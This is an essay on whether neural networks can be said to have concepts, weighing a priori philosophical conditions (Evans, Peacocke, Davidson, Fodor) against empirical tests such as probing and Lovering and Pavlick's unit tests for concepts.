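# Empirical and a priori criteria for attributing concepts to neural networks

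## What it means to say that a network has a concept

Concept attribution is the claim that a system has, or represents, a concept. Psychologists make such claims about infants and animals, and researchers now make them about artificial neural networks. *Activations as Features* (2025), a paper on automated essay scoring, lists sentiment, space and time among the things that earlier work had found inside large language models. Philosophers have argued about concepts for far longer, and many of them defend conditions on having a concept by reflecting on what concepts are, before anyone examines a network. Such a condition is an a priori criterion. An empirical criterion is justified by what it helps to explain or predict, and later findings can overturn it. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers disagree about which kind should decide whether a network has a concept.

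### The coffee case

Suppose a researcher feeds a language model several thousand sentences, half of them about coffee, and records the model's internal activity at one point for each sentence. She then trains a small classifier to tell from these records alone whether a sentence is about coffee. On sentences held out of training, the classifier is right 95% of the time. Does the model have the concept of coffee?

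A neural network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that each unit computes a weighted sum and passes the result through a further function, and that training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer prediction errors. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the layer's activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. The coffee classifier receives only these points, not the sentences themselves, and its 95% score means that the points for coffee sentences fall mostly on one side of a boundary.

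A philosopher who sets the conditions for having a concept in advance could have said, before seeing the result, whether it would show that the model has the concept of coffee. Suppose she requires the ability to sort things under the concept and to draw the right inferences with it. Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), takes this to be the mainstream view in twentieth-century English-language philosophy of mind, and he wrote the paper to refute it. By her standard, the 95% accuracy is almost irrelevant, because the classifier did the sorting rather than the model, and nobody checked whether the model will infer "she spilled a drink" from "she spilled her coffee". Fodor's own condition also leaves the question open. He holds that having the concept of coffee means being able to think about coffee as such, and a classifier's accuracy does not show that the model thinks about anything.

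An interpretability researcher, whose field tries to explain trained networks by their internal workings, would more likely answer yes, or nearly. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, count a network's internal output as having a concept if a simple classifier can learn from it to tell the instances apart. By that criterion, the network in the coffee experiment has the concept of coffee. Freiesleben's criterion is stricter. It requires that some part of the model be active when instances of the concept appear, and that removing or altering that part remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. The coffee experiment tests only whether such a part is active.

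A naturalist would accept neither standard as settled, and would treat her own criterion and any verdict based on it as provisional. Naturalists hold that philosophy is continuous with science, a position often traced to W. V. Quine, and they defend theories by what those theories explain. In this spirit, the chapter *Concepts* (2023) in the book *Cognitive Ontology* proposes treating concepts as functional kinds, which we tell apart partly by their history and partly by the thinker's abilities to discriminate and infer, because many research programmes in cognitive science already do so. To assess the coffee result, a naturalist would ask how the pattern arose in training, what the model does with it, and whether crediting the model with a concept lets us predict anything we couldn't predict from the correlation between its activations and talk of coffee.

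### Vehicle and content

To state what the experiment shows, we need a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. A representation is an internal state that stands for something. The vehicle is the state, and the content is what it stands for. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. In the coffee case, the vehicle might be the direction in activation space along which coffee sentences differ from the rest, and the content might be coffee.

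Interpretability researchers often use "features" both for what a network represents and for the parts of the network that represent it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on LessWrong, collects examples from well-known papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but in the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which places them in the image. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this usage obscures the difference between studying what contents models learn to represent and studying which vehicles carry those contents.

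The coffee result tells us more about the vehicle than about the content. It identifies a layer that contains the information, but does not show that the information concerns coffee rather than hot drinks, or the mere word "coffee". If none of the other sentences mentioned tea, the classifier did not have to tell these apart. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) raises the same worry about Bau and colleagues' report that an image network learned the concept "airplane" while learning to classify airfields and hangars. Räz observes that the network may instead be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

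Activations can also carry information about something without representing it. Williams and colleagues reserve "representation" for an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. The classifier would still score 95% if the activations carried information about coffee that no later layer used.

The words "property", "category", "feature" and "concept" have different meanings here. A property, such as being coffee or being bitter, belongs to things whether or not anyone thinks about them. A category is a collection of things that go together, such as all coffee. "Feature" is best reserved for a vehicle of representation, which is a direction or other unit in activation space that some method proposes as a meaningful part. A concept is what a thinker uses to sort things and build thoughts.

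The differences matter because each can occur without the others. English speakers hear a categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but according to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they need not have any representation of /r/ that they can use in deliberate thinking. They can therefore sort the sounds without having a concept of /r/. We also have concepts of individual people, which don't sort things into kinds. Two concepts can also share one category. In Fodor's example, Granny's favourite animals happen to be dogs, but thinking about Granny's favourite animals does not amount to thinking about dogs as dogs. Like English speakers with /r/ and /l/, a language model might reliably separate coffee from everything else without having a representation of coffee that it can use in thinking.

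The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the information a thinker stores about what the concept refers to. Most people's conception of coffee includes caffeine, mugs and breakfast. A classifier trained on sentences about coffee can use any of this information.

### What kind of thing a concept is

Scholars disagree about what "concept" refers to, and where a researcher should look for one depends on the answer. Psychologists tend to use the word for internal representations, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), while logicians use it for sets of real and possible objects. Philosophers of mind have proposed that concepts are properties, senses, inferential rules or abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) identifies three main options.

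The prevailing view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental particulars, meaning representations in a thinker's head that have causal effects and combine into thoughts. Its defenders argue that nothing else explains how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, or how a physical process can also be a rational one. Daniel Dennett objected with the example of a chess computer. We may rightly say the computer thinks it is good to get the queen out early, although we know from its program that none of its representations has that content. If concepts are mental particulars, finding the concept of coffee in a network means finding a state that recurs whenever the model deals with coffee and that affects what happens next. Probing fits this view best, since it at least examines the network's internal states.

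Other philosophers, Michael Dummett among them, identify concepts with abilities. Having the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Dummett argued that explaining our understanding of a word by an item that comes to mind leads to a regress, because we would still have to explain what makes that item mean anything. Critics reply that a list of abilities leaves the mental processes behind them unexplained. If concepts are abilities, one should look first at what a network does across many tasks. Its activations may help to explain the ability, but they are not the concept. Räz also ties concepts to abilities, but he locates possession of a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, in the activation patterns of hidden layers. An ability theorist who cares only about what the whole system can do would disagree.

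On the remaining view, concepts are abstract objects, usually senses as Gottlob Frege understood them. A sense is a way of presenting something. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man under two senses, which is why it can be news that Orwell is Blair. Christopher Peacocke, who holds a view of this kind, argues that concepts can't be mental representations, because a mental representation has to be in someone's mind, while there can be concepts that nobody will ever acquire because human beings are too limited or will die out too soon. Defenders of mental particulars answer that a type of representation can exist without an instance, just as a word can exist before anyone has spoken it. If Peacocke is right, researchers will never find a concept inside a network and can only ask whether the network meets the conditions for grasping one. A good test would be whether the model treats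 "coffee" and another description of the same drink as different ways of thinking of it, so that it could be informative to learn that they refer to the same thing.

The parties to this dispute disagree about how to study the mind, not just about how to use the word "concept". Fodor thinks representations are indispensable to that study, so from his standpoint Dummett's refusal to allow them imposes a priori constraints where none belong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the proposal to settle the dispute by labelling the different notions concepts₁, concepts₂ and concepts₃. It argues that one could equally label humans as evolutionary biology describes them "humans₁" and humans as creationists describe them "humans₂", and call that dispute verbal too.

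### What "a priori" covers

In arguments about networks that charge can mean different things, and an objection to one of them need not touch the rest.

Some criteria are claims of conceptual necessity, for example that nothing could have the concept of coffee unless it also had some particular ability. Philosophers test these claims against intuitions about imagined cases. An accuracy score can't refute such a claim, because the claim is about what would count as having a concept, not about what any network does. But doubts about the intuitions can weaken it. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported in 2001 that East Asian and Western participants judged some classic thought experiments differently, though Machery and colleagues later found evidence that some of the intuitions may be universal.

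In other cases researchers bring in a theory from cognitive science. Lovering and Pavlick took their conditions from Fodor's 1998 book and turned several of them into tests. The theory predates any study of the networks, so it is a priori relative to them. But its supporters defend it partly by what it explains about human thought, and evidence about humans could count against it. Lovering and Pavlick say that the conditions they use are fairly uncontroversial and would probably carry over to rival theories, and they do not claim that Fodor's theory should be the standard.

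Other definitions are stipulations, which someone adopts for a purpose and admits are optional. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a discrete latent variable, meaning an unobserved factor with a limited number of values, each matching an attribute that people can interpret, such as tense, sentiment or topic. Coffee could be one value of a topic variable. On this definition, the concept is part of the process that generates the text, and the network's activations at best track it. A philosopher would call this a property, but it is acceptable as a working definition, and the paper needs it to derive a mathematical link between activations and the variables behind a text. Räz is equally open about his choice, calling his account of concept possession an "undemanding" explication, meaning a precise replacement for a vague notion. A stipulation does harm only when writers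 drop the qualifier and turn "the activations track the concept, as defined" into "the network has the concept".

Williams and colleagues consider the complaint that armchair theorising does not advance interpretability, and they accept it for philosophy that relies on a priori reasoning and arguments from principle. This concession weakens claims of conceptual necessity, but it gives no reason to reject a theory based on evidence about people. It also does not apply to stipulations, because nobody presents them as discoveries.

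### Being, having and showing

A criterion can also fail by answering the wrong question. What concepts are, what it takes to have one, and what counts as evidence of having one are separate questions. Freiesleben answers the second without answering the first. He calls the debate about what concepts are a minefield and declines to enter it, but he says that someone who has the concept of a metro can decide fairly competently that it applies to the systems in Munich and London, and can do certain things with the concept. He adds that learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers well and fail with negative ones.

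Having a concept is different from showing that one has it. Fodor considers people who are colour-blind. If having the concept of red requires telling red things from others, colour-blind people lack it. But if telling them apart is only the usual evidence of having the concept, a colour-blind person who reasons sensibly about traffic lights and ripe tomatoes may well have it and merely fail one test of it. Lovering and Pavlick similarly note that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

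If we treat the 95% coffee figure as evidence that the model has the concept, it supports that claim but leaves other explanations possible. If we treat it as the definition of having the concept, the question is settled, and no later experiment could show that the model lacked the concept all along.

Researchers gather evidence about networks mainly in three ways. In probing, they train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a label such as "about coffee" from a network's activations. In interventions, they change the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. In dictionary learning, they express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, without listing concepts in advance.

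Researchers make choices before they measure whether a network has a concept. *Activations as Features* acknowledges one such choice: researchers use linear probes because they hope that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) selects direction, distance and topology as its spatial concepts and asks, among other things, whether models can compose them. An experiment can measure how well a model composes them, but the researchers assumed beforehand that this ability matters to having a spatial concept at all.

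## Conditions on concepts laid down before looking inside a network

The best-known statement of the requirement that a thinker be able to combine a concept with others is the Generality Constraint, from the philosopher Gareth Evans's posthumous book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that if Ruth can think that Anna is happy, she must also be able to think that Anna is tall, or late, or anything else Ruth has a conception of being. She must also be able to think that Ben is happy, or anyone else she can think about. Evans made an exception for predicates that don't suit their subject, so Ruth can still meet the constraint even if she can make no sense of the thought that Anna is divisible by three.

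Evans argued from what thoughts have in common. When Ruth thinks that Anna is happy and later that Ben is happy, she uses one ability twice, the ability to think of someone as happy. If the two thoughts had nothing in common, so that having one brought her no nearer to the other, we could credit her with two thoughts but would have no reason to credit her with a concept of happiness. By the same constraint, a language model with the concept of coffee could think that coffee is cold, that coffee is expensive, and that the neighbours hate coffee. A classifier that separates coffee sentences from other sentences doesn't test whether the model can do this. The constraint also doesn't specify where in a network to look, because Evans framed it in terms of abilities to avoid committing himself to symbols in the head.

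Philosophers disagree about how much recombination is enough. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker version. The difference would matter for a network that combined "coffee" with most predicates it could handle but failed on a few.

### What a thinker must infer, and whether it must speak

Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract senses, proceeds concept by concept in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). For each concept he looks for a possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must do in order to have it, and he holds that this condition also settles which concept it is. His worked case is "and". Write C for the concept in question. A thinker has it if she finds three kinds of step compelling:

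- from p and q, taken separately, to p C q
- from p C q to p
- from p C q to q

To have the concept of conjunction, a thinker must find inferences such as the one from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold" compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything more basic. Someone who had memorised that one inference but could not follow any other example would not have the concept.

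The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines an explanation, of the kind Peacocke gives, for why these steps pick out "and" rather than "or". On this account, we assign a logical word the meaning that makes the inferences people draw with it preserve truth. If C meant "or", the step from p C q to p would lead from a truth to a falsehood whenever only q was true. The first step guarantees that p C q is true when both parts are true, and the other two guarantee that it is true only then.

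This account is attractive because if someone rejected all three steps, we would conclude that she meant something else by "and". But the method has trouble with experts who disagree. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published a supposed counterexample to the rule that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p. Timothy Williamson has argued that McGee plainly still has the concept *if*, and that having it does not require any particular inference. Peacocke's defenders can answer that McGee still finds the inference compelling even where he rejects it. The difficulty is greater outside logic, because nobody has a comparable list of steps that everyone with the concept of coffee must find compelling.

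Donald Davidson set a much stricter condition in "Rational Animals" (1982), arguing that a creature without language has no thoughts, and so no concepts. He discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak, doesn't see it swerve and climb a maple, and barks up at the oak. We naturally say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson questioned whether the dog thinks of the tree as an oak, or even as a tree, because that would require many other beliefs about trees, which we have no grounds to attribute to it.

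In his main argument, Davidson claimed that to have beliefs, one needs the concept of belief. He supported this with the case of surprise: if I am surprised to find no coin in my pocket, I notice a contrast between what I believed and how things are. So I must grasp that a belief can be false, which takes some idea of objective truth. Two people who talk to each other acquire that idea, because each has to treat the other as speaking about a world they share. Davidson admitted that he could not show that only communication supplies it. This is a large gap in the argument, and people who credit infants and animals with concepts will want to use it. It is also not clear that language models meet the condition. They produce sentences, but Davidson required communication about a shared world, which a researcher could not establish from activations alone.

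### Fodor's five conditions

Evans, Peacocke and Davidson all made claims about what having a concept or a thought must involve. The second chapter of Fodor's *Concepts* (1998) lists conditions that look similar but have a different status. Lovering and Pavlick based their tests on this list.

Fodor sets five conditions on a theory of concepts. It must treat concepts as mental particulars that can be causes and effects. It must also treat them as categories that thinkers apply to things, rightly or wrongly. For example, a cat called Greycat falls under CAT, and someone who takes him for a meatloaf applies MEATLOAF by mistake. Concepts must be the constituents of thoughts, and often of other concepts, and whatever they make up must inherit its content from these constituents. Quite a lot of concepts must be learned. Finally, concepts must be public, so that people who differ greatly in what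 they know can share them, as Fodor and Einstein share TRIANGLE.

Fodor calls these conditions "fallible but not negotiable". They are not negotiable for anyone who keeps the representational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation on inner representations. Fodor claims that the conditions follow from that theory together with some assumptions about human capacities, which he calls contingent but hardly possible to doubt seriously. He therefore offers the conditions as consequences of a theory he considers the only serious one available, not as truths of reflection, and they might have to be given up if a better theory replaced it.

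Fodor and Evans differ most sharply over recombination. Fodor grants that it is conceptually possible for a mind to grasp that Mary loves John without being able to grasp that John loves Mary, but he thinks that, as a matter of empirical fact, there are no such minds. Evans's constraint rules them out in advance. If psychologists reported such a creature, Fodor would have to give up a generalisation, whereas a follower of Evans would say that the creature was not really thinking that Mary loves John.

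One part of the list does come close to conceptual necessity. Fodor says that nothing could be the concept CAT unless cats satisfied it. But he separates having the concept from passing a test for it, as with colour-blind people and red. However well lit a cat is, he says, failing to recognise it would not prove that you lacked the concept.

Fodor also uses his conditions to judge measurements. If an experimental procedure distinguished his concept DOG from Aristotle's, he would take that as a strong reason to doubt that the procedure measured concept possession. Many researchers would prefer to say that the two concepts are similar rather than identical, but Fodor replies that similarity presupposes identity. Paul Churchland had proposed treating concepts as positions in a many-dimensional space, so that two people's concepts are similar if their positions are. Suppose two people disagree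 about how crooked Richard Nixon was. Fodor argues that their positions for Nixon are comparable only if both of their spaces have a dimension for crookedness, in which case they already share the concept of crookedness exactly.

This objection applies to comparisons between networks, because training does not label the dimensions of activation space. Laakso and Cottrell answered it in 2000 by comparing the distances between points within one network with the corresponding distances within another. The same inputs can lie close together in two networks even when no unit in one matches a unit in the other. Their method removes the need for shared dimensions, but matching distances may not amount to matching contents, since the same pattern of distances might in principle fit more than one subject matter.

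### The systematicity argument

Compositionality does the most work in Fodor's list, and he had already used it against neural networks. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple connected units. Their argument runs from a fact about speakers to a claim about the structure of mental representations:

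1. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and the same goes for many other pairs. (Empirical.)
2. To understand a sentence is to think the thought it expresses. (A theoretical assumption, which they attribute to most psychologists.)
3. So anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. (Follows from 1 and 2, though they also treat it as an observation about people in its own right.)
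4. Thinking a thought involves being in a state that represents something. (A theoretical assumption, which they say connectionists share.)
5. The best explanation of 3 is that the representations behind the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. (Empirical, since a better explanation could replace it.)
6. So mental representations have constituent structure. (Follows from 3, 4 and 5.)
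7. Connectionist models represent things by nodes whose links are only causal, so their representations have no constituent structure. (A claim about a class of models, open to counterexample.)
8. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which psychology describes it. It may still run on one. (Follows from 6 and 7.)

To support the first premise, they compare native speakers with someone who learns a language from a phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. They limit the claim to grammar, since someone can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

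The step from language to thought has drawn criticism. Salje (2018), in *Talking our way to systematicity*, sees something right in the idea that thought must be as systematic as the language that expresses it, but says that this premise needs support. The inference to shared parts is also open to revision. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* presents Fodor's 1987 version as an inference to the best empirical explanation, so it holds only until someone finds a better explanation.

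Andy Clark objected in 1989 that the link between being able to think one thought and being able to think its reversal, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", is conceptual. A state that came without the ability to think such related thoughts would not count as a thought. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn mistook part of the meaning of "thought" for a discovery about minds. Brian McLaughlin replied in 1993 that this would make the challenge to connectionists harder, since any physical basis for thought would then have to produce systematicity. That is a good reply for brains, but Clark's view has a different consequence for artificial networks. It implies that an unsystematic network would not be thinking, whereas on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view it would be a poor model of human thought.

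Fodor and Pylyshyn also explain why a list of active features cannot replace structure. Suppose a system represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally by switching on features for John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating and Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would switch on exactly the same features. Adding a feature for each combination, such as "agent who loves Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the number of basic features would then approach the number of sentences. Similarly, reading "John", "Mary" and "loves" separately from a network's activations does not show that the network keeps track of who loves whom.

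Paul Smolensky tried to solve the problem within connectionism. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes his models as an attempt to provide combinatorial syntax without a classical system of symbols. Smolensky gives each word a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and each grammatical role another. To put John in the agent role, the network multiplies every number in John's vector by every number in the agent vector, which yields a table of numbers written John ⊗ agent. For the two people in "John loves Mary" the network then holds the sum

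John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient

and for "Mary loves John" it holds Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient. These are different tables, although they have the same ingredients. If the role vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other, multiplying the table by the agent vector returns the vector for whoever did the loving.

Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a written sentence always contains its parts, whereas the sum does not contain the vector for John as a separate item that could cause anything. They added that a network need not be systematic, since one could equally wire it to represent only one of the two thoughts. I think the second point is stronger, because the fact that a model can be systematic does not explain why people always are. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) also defends the 1988 argument against Smolensky, Clark and other critics. Researchers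 have since tested trained networks for systematicity directly, which Fodor and Pylyshyn did not do.

### From having a concept to causal structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for structured representations from a premise about what people can understand. Martin Davies started instead from the concept of a thinker. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he drew on the common-sense picture of people as beings who have concepts and make inferences to argue for the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses inner representations with sentence-like structure. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004), he described a companion version of the argument as "relatively non-empirical in character".

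He begins roughly where Evans and Peacocke stop. A thinker uses the same concept in many thoughts, and having the concept commits her to inferences of certain forms. Ruth, for example, infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and "Ben is late" from "Ben is late and Anna is cross". If she has the concept *and*, she makes both inferences because they have the same form.

Davies then reads "because" causally. Ruth's inferences of this form must have a common causal explanation, which means that one mechanism in her produces them all. He calls this property causal systematicity. A look-up table lacks it, even if it gives the same answers as Ruth to every question it covers, because it stores each inference as a separate entry, such as "it is cold and wet" beside "it is cold". Deleting one entry would remove only that inference, whereas damage to Ruth's mechanism would affect all of them.

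Davies then argues from mechanism to syntax. A single mechanism can deal with many different thoughts only if the states that trigger it share a property it can respond to. It cannot respond to meaning directly, since only physical properties affect it. So all Ruth's states with contents of the form "p and q" must share a physical property. Davies counts a property as syntactic if it is physical, goes with a particular kind of content and helps determine what the state causes. Ruth's states therefore have syntax, and Davies concludes that she has a language of thought.

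A critic might resist the causal reading of "because". When we say that Ruth accepts an inference because of its form, we may be giving her reason without saying what happens in her brain. The notion of syntax is also rather weak, since a physical property that several states share need not be a symbol, let alone one with a place in a sentence. If a network's "and" states all lay along one direction in activation space, and later layers responded to that direction, the network might satisfy Davies's definition without having anything Fodor would call a language.

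Davies took connectionism to be opposed to the language of thought, and an example of Smolensky's helps to show why. Subtracting the activation pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it is in cups, a hot brown liquid with a curved surface. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves a pattern that represents something dry and granular. Smolensky thought that such patterns had a family resemblance but no common core. If he is right about some network, its coffee states may share no physical property, and it may have no single mechanism that handles coffee as such. By Davies's argument, that network would not have the concept of coffee.

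### Learning about the brain from an armchair

Davies saw that his argument seemed to prove too much. Ruth can know that she is a thinker by reflecting on her own mind, and she can learn from the philosophical argument that every thinker has a language of thought. It follows that she has one. She has then reached a conclusion about how her brain works without any empirical investigation.

He called this the problem of armchair knowledge, and in *A principled solution to the problem of armchair knowledge* he treats the language-of-thought argument as one of three instances. Another starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that nobody could think about water without a suitable connection to actual water. If they are right, and Ruth knows by reflection that she is thinking that water is wet, she could apparently prove without looking that her surroundings contain or have contained water.

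Davies accepts the premises and the logic but denies that the argument can settle the question. His answer relies on the idea of warrant, which most writers in this debate use to mean some kind of justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant*. Ordinarily, if I am justified in believing the premises of a valid argument, I can gain a justification for its conclusion by inferring it from them. Davies holds that this fails when my evidence for a premise counts as evidence only if I already accept the conclusion.

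Wright (2003), in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, gives an example. You hear an airport agent utter the words of a final boarding call for Minneapolis. You infer that she has just warned passengers in English that the flight is about to close. It follows that she understands some English. But you could not learn that she understands English in this way, because you already assumed it when you treated the sounds as a warning. If you had wondered whether she was repeating syllables by rote, the announcement would not have removed your doubt.

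Ruth's case is supposed to be similar. When she concludes by reflection that she is a thinker, she assumes that nothing disqualifies her, such as her inferences coming from a look-up table. If she seriously doubted this assumption, reflection would not reassure her. So her reflective warrant does not extend to the conclusion about her brain, which still needs evidence from neuroscience. *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism* disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the faulty arguments beg the question against people who already have reasons to doubt the conclusion, so Davies does not need a special limit on the transfer of warrant.

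On either reply, Ruth cannot learn about her brain without empirical research, but the conditional premise that all thinkers have a language of thought remains. If neuroscientists found that human brains have no language of thought, that premise and the belief that we are thinkers could not both be true.

### A network without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small network to show what such a finding might look like. Their condition concerned beliefs rather than concepts. Common sense, they argued, treats each belief as a separate state with its own content and its own causal role. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train has stopped running. If he infers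 that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about which of these beliefs he used. Ramsey and colleagues called this set of assumptions propositional modularity.

Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It was trained to classify 16 propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". Each proposition was encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, with the first eight representing the animal and the last eight the feature attributed to it. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised to propositions outside its training set. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. Network B was trained in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have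 eggs".

An older kind of memory model had a labelled node for each proposition, so one could point to what had been added. Here the weights differed throughout. Every weight helped to store many propositions, and every answer drew on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network used its information about dogs' fur in answering a question about cats. They also found no feature, described in terms of units and weights, that all networks storing "Dogs have fur" shared.

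They concluded that if models like these are right about human memory, people have no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat. They did not claim that the models were right, and they called the networks tiny toys.

Several people suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the missing states might be patterns of activation. Each proposition has its own pattern. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a belief lasts, while an activation pattern exists only as long as the network is processing the input. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. To the suggestion that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, they replied that the dispositions in such a network are not separable, so one cannot be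 at work while another is idle. Concepts last too, so anyone who identifies a concept with a pattern that a probe picks out must answer the same objection.

The evidence for inseparability is weaker than the argument built on it. Ramsey and colleagues inspected the weights but did not test whether removing one proposition would leave the others intact. They conceded that a hidden system of separate storage might exist and that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but they put the burden of proof on critics. Their network also had only four hidden units for sixteen propositions, which left little room for separate storage, and a much larger network might store propositions separately.

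Clark replied that science can also describe a network at a higher level than its units and weights. Researchers can group its activation patterns by similarity, a method called cluster analysis, and networks with quite different weights may turn out to group their inputs alike. That shared grouping would be the common property that Ramsey and colleagues could not find. Smolensky argued in 1995 that "believes that p" can also pick out a genuine kind in connectionist psychology. In the simplified case of a network with no hidden units, the answer to "Dogs have fur" depends on whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. All the settings of the weights that make the answer "true" lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible settings, so networks that accept the proposition have this in common however much their weights differ.

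These replies deal well with the complaint that the networks have nothing in common, but less well with the Clouseau example. A region of weight space shows that a network would accept a proposition, but not whether that proposition, rather than another, was responsible for a given answer. To establish that, one would have to show that some part of the network can be active or idle on its own. In his reply to a later proposal of Clark's, Stich called their disagreements relatively fussy and technical, and devoted most of the reply to the larger issues behind them.

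### Denying the concept or revising the condition

Other critics questioned whether common sense includes the condition. Corbi, in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, rejects the picture of everyday psychological states as discrete. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, goes further and argues that everyday psychology places no substantive constraint on the underlying architecture. If she is right, no discovery about the brain's architecture could show that people lack beliefs. By the same reasoning, a network's architecture alone could not show that it lacks beliefs or concepts.

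Davies and Ramsey and colleagues leave us with the same kind of choice. When a system seems to think but lacks the inner structure that a condition requires of thinkers, we can deny that it thinks or give up the condition. If the system is a human being, most people would give up the condition, because we use beliefs and concepts every day to explain and predict what others do, and that practice is more secure than a philosophical argument for hidden structure. People are readier to deny that an artificial network has a concept, because they have less at stake in saying that it does.

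This difference in treatment needs a justification. If we would drop a condition after learning that human brains fail it, we cannot use it to exclude a network that fails it in the same way. We could reasonably say that a great deal of other evidence supports attributing concepts to humans, and that a network needs comparable evidence. But we would then be excluding a network for lacking that evidence, rather than for failing the structural condition.

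Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for deciding whether a rejected theory was wrong about its entities or whether those entities never existed. When Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's astronomy, people concluded that Ptolemy had been wrong about the planets, not that there were no planets. When Lavoisier replaced the older theory of burning, chemists decided that phlogiston did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in how deeply the new theory's entities differ from the old ones, and they admitted that this is a judgement call. They quoted William Lycan, who was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief and still say that there are beliefs, whose nature a mature psychology would reveal. They objected that on a view this liberal, we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

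## Turning Fodor's conditions into tests

To test whether a network meets one of Fodor's conditions, researchers must first decide which measurable result would count as meeting it. In 2022 Lovering and Pavlick did this for four of his five conditions, in what is probably the fullest attempt to make an existing theory of concepts testable. Their image models and tools date from that year or earlier, so the results are out of date, but anyone repeating the tests on a current model would have to decide the same questions.

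"Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks" borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where programmers check each part of a program against a definite right answer. It describes a network as a set of functions. One turns a picture into activations, and another turns the activations into a name for what the picture shows. It adds two functions that the network does not need for its normal work. A detector decides whether the activations contain a given concept, and an ablation function removes the concept from them. The paper then states each of Fodor's conditions as a requirement on these functions.

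| Fodor's condition | Test | What a system must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things in the world, and people share them | Grounding | Name pictures as an ideal human observer would |
| Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of other concepts | Types | Represent "vertical" so that one detector finds it whatever shape comes with it |
| Same condition | Modularity | Keep its other concepts intact after losing one |
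| Concepts are causes and effects | Causality | Name pictures as if blind to the removed concept, and otherwise as before |
| Many concepts are learned | None | |

Lovering and Pavlick dropped the condition about learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. The grounding test merges two conditions and captures neither fully. Fodor wants inner representations to be tied to the world, whereas the test checks only names. Lovering and Pavlick argued that this gap would close if a system also passed the causality test, because the representations behind its names would then have to respond to what is in the picture. The tests for constituents cover only simple conjunctions such as "oval and horizontal", where order makes no difference. A system could pass them and still confuse "John loves Mary" with "Mary loves John".

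### Eighteen invented classes

Lovering and Pavlick built their pictures from eight atomic concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two strokes (clean and fuzzy). Each combination of a layout, a shape and a stroke made one class, which gave 18 classes with invented names. For example, a "dax" is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Each class had 1,000 training pictures. Because they invented the classes, they could be sure that the correct analysis of each one was a conjunction of simpler concepts, as Fodor's theory requires.

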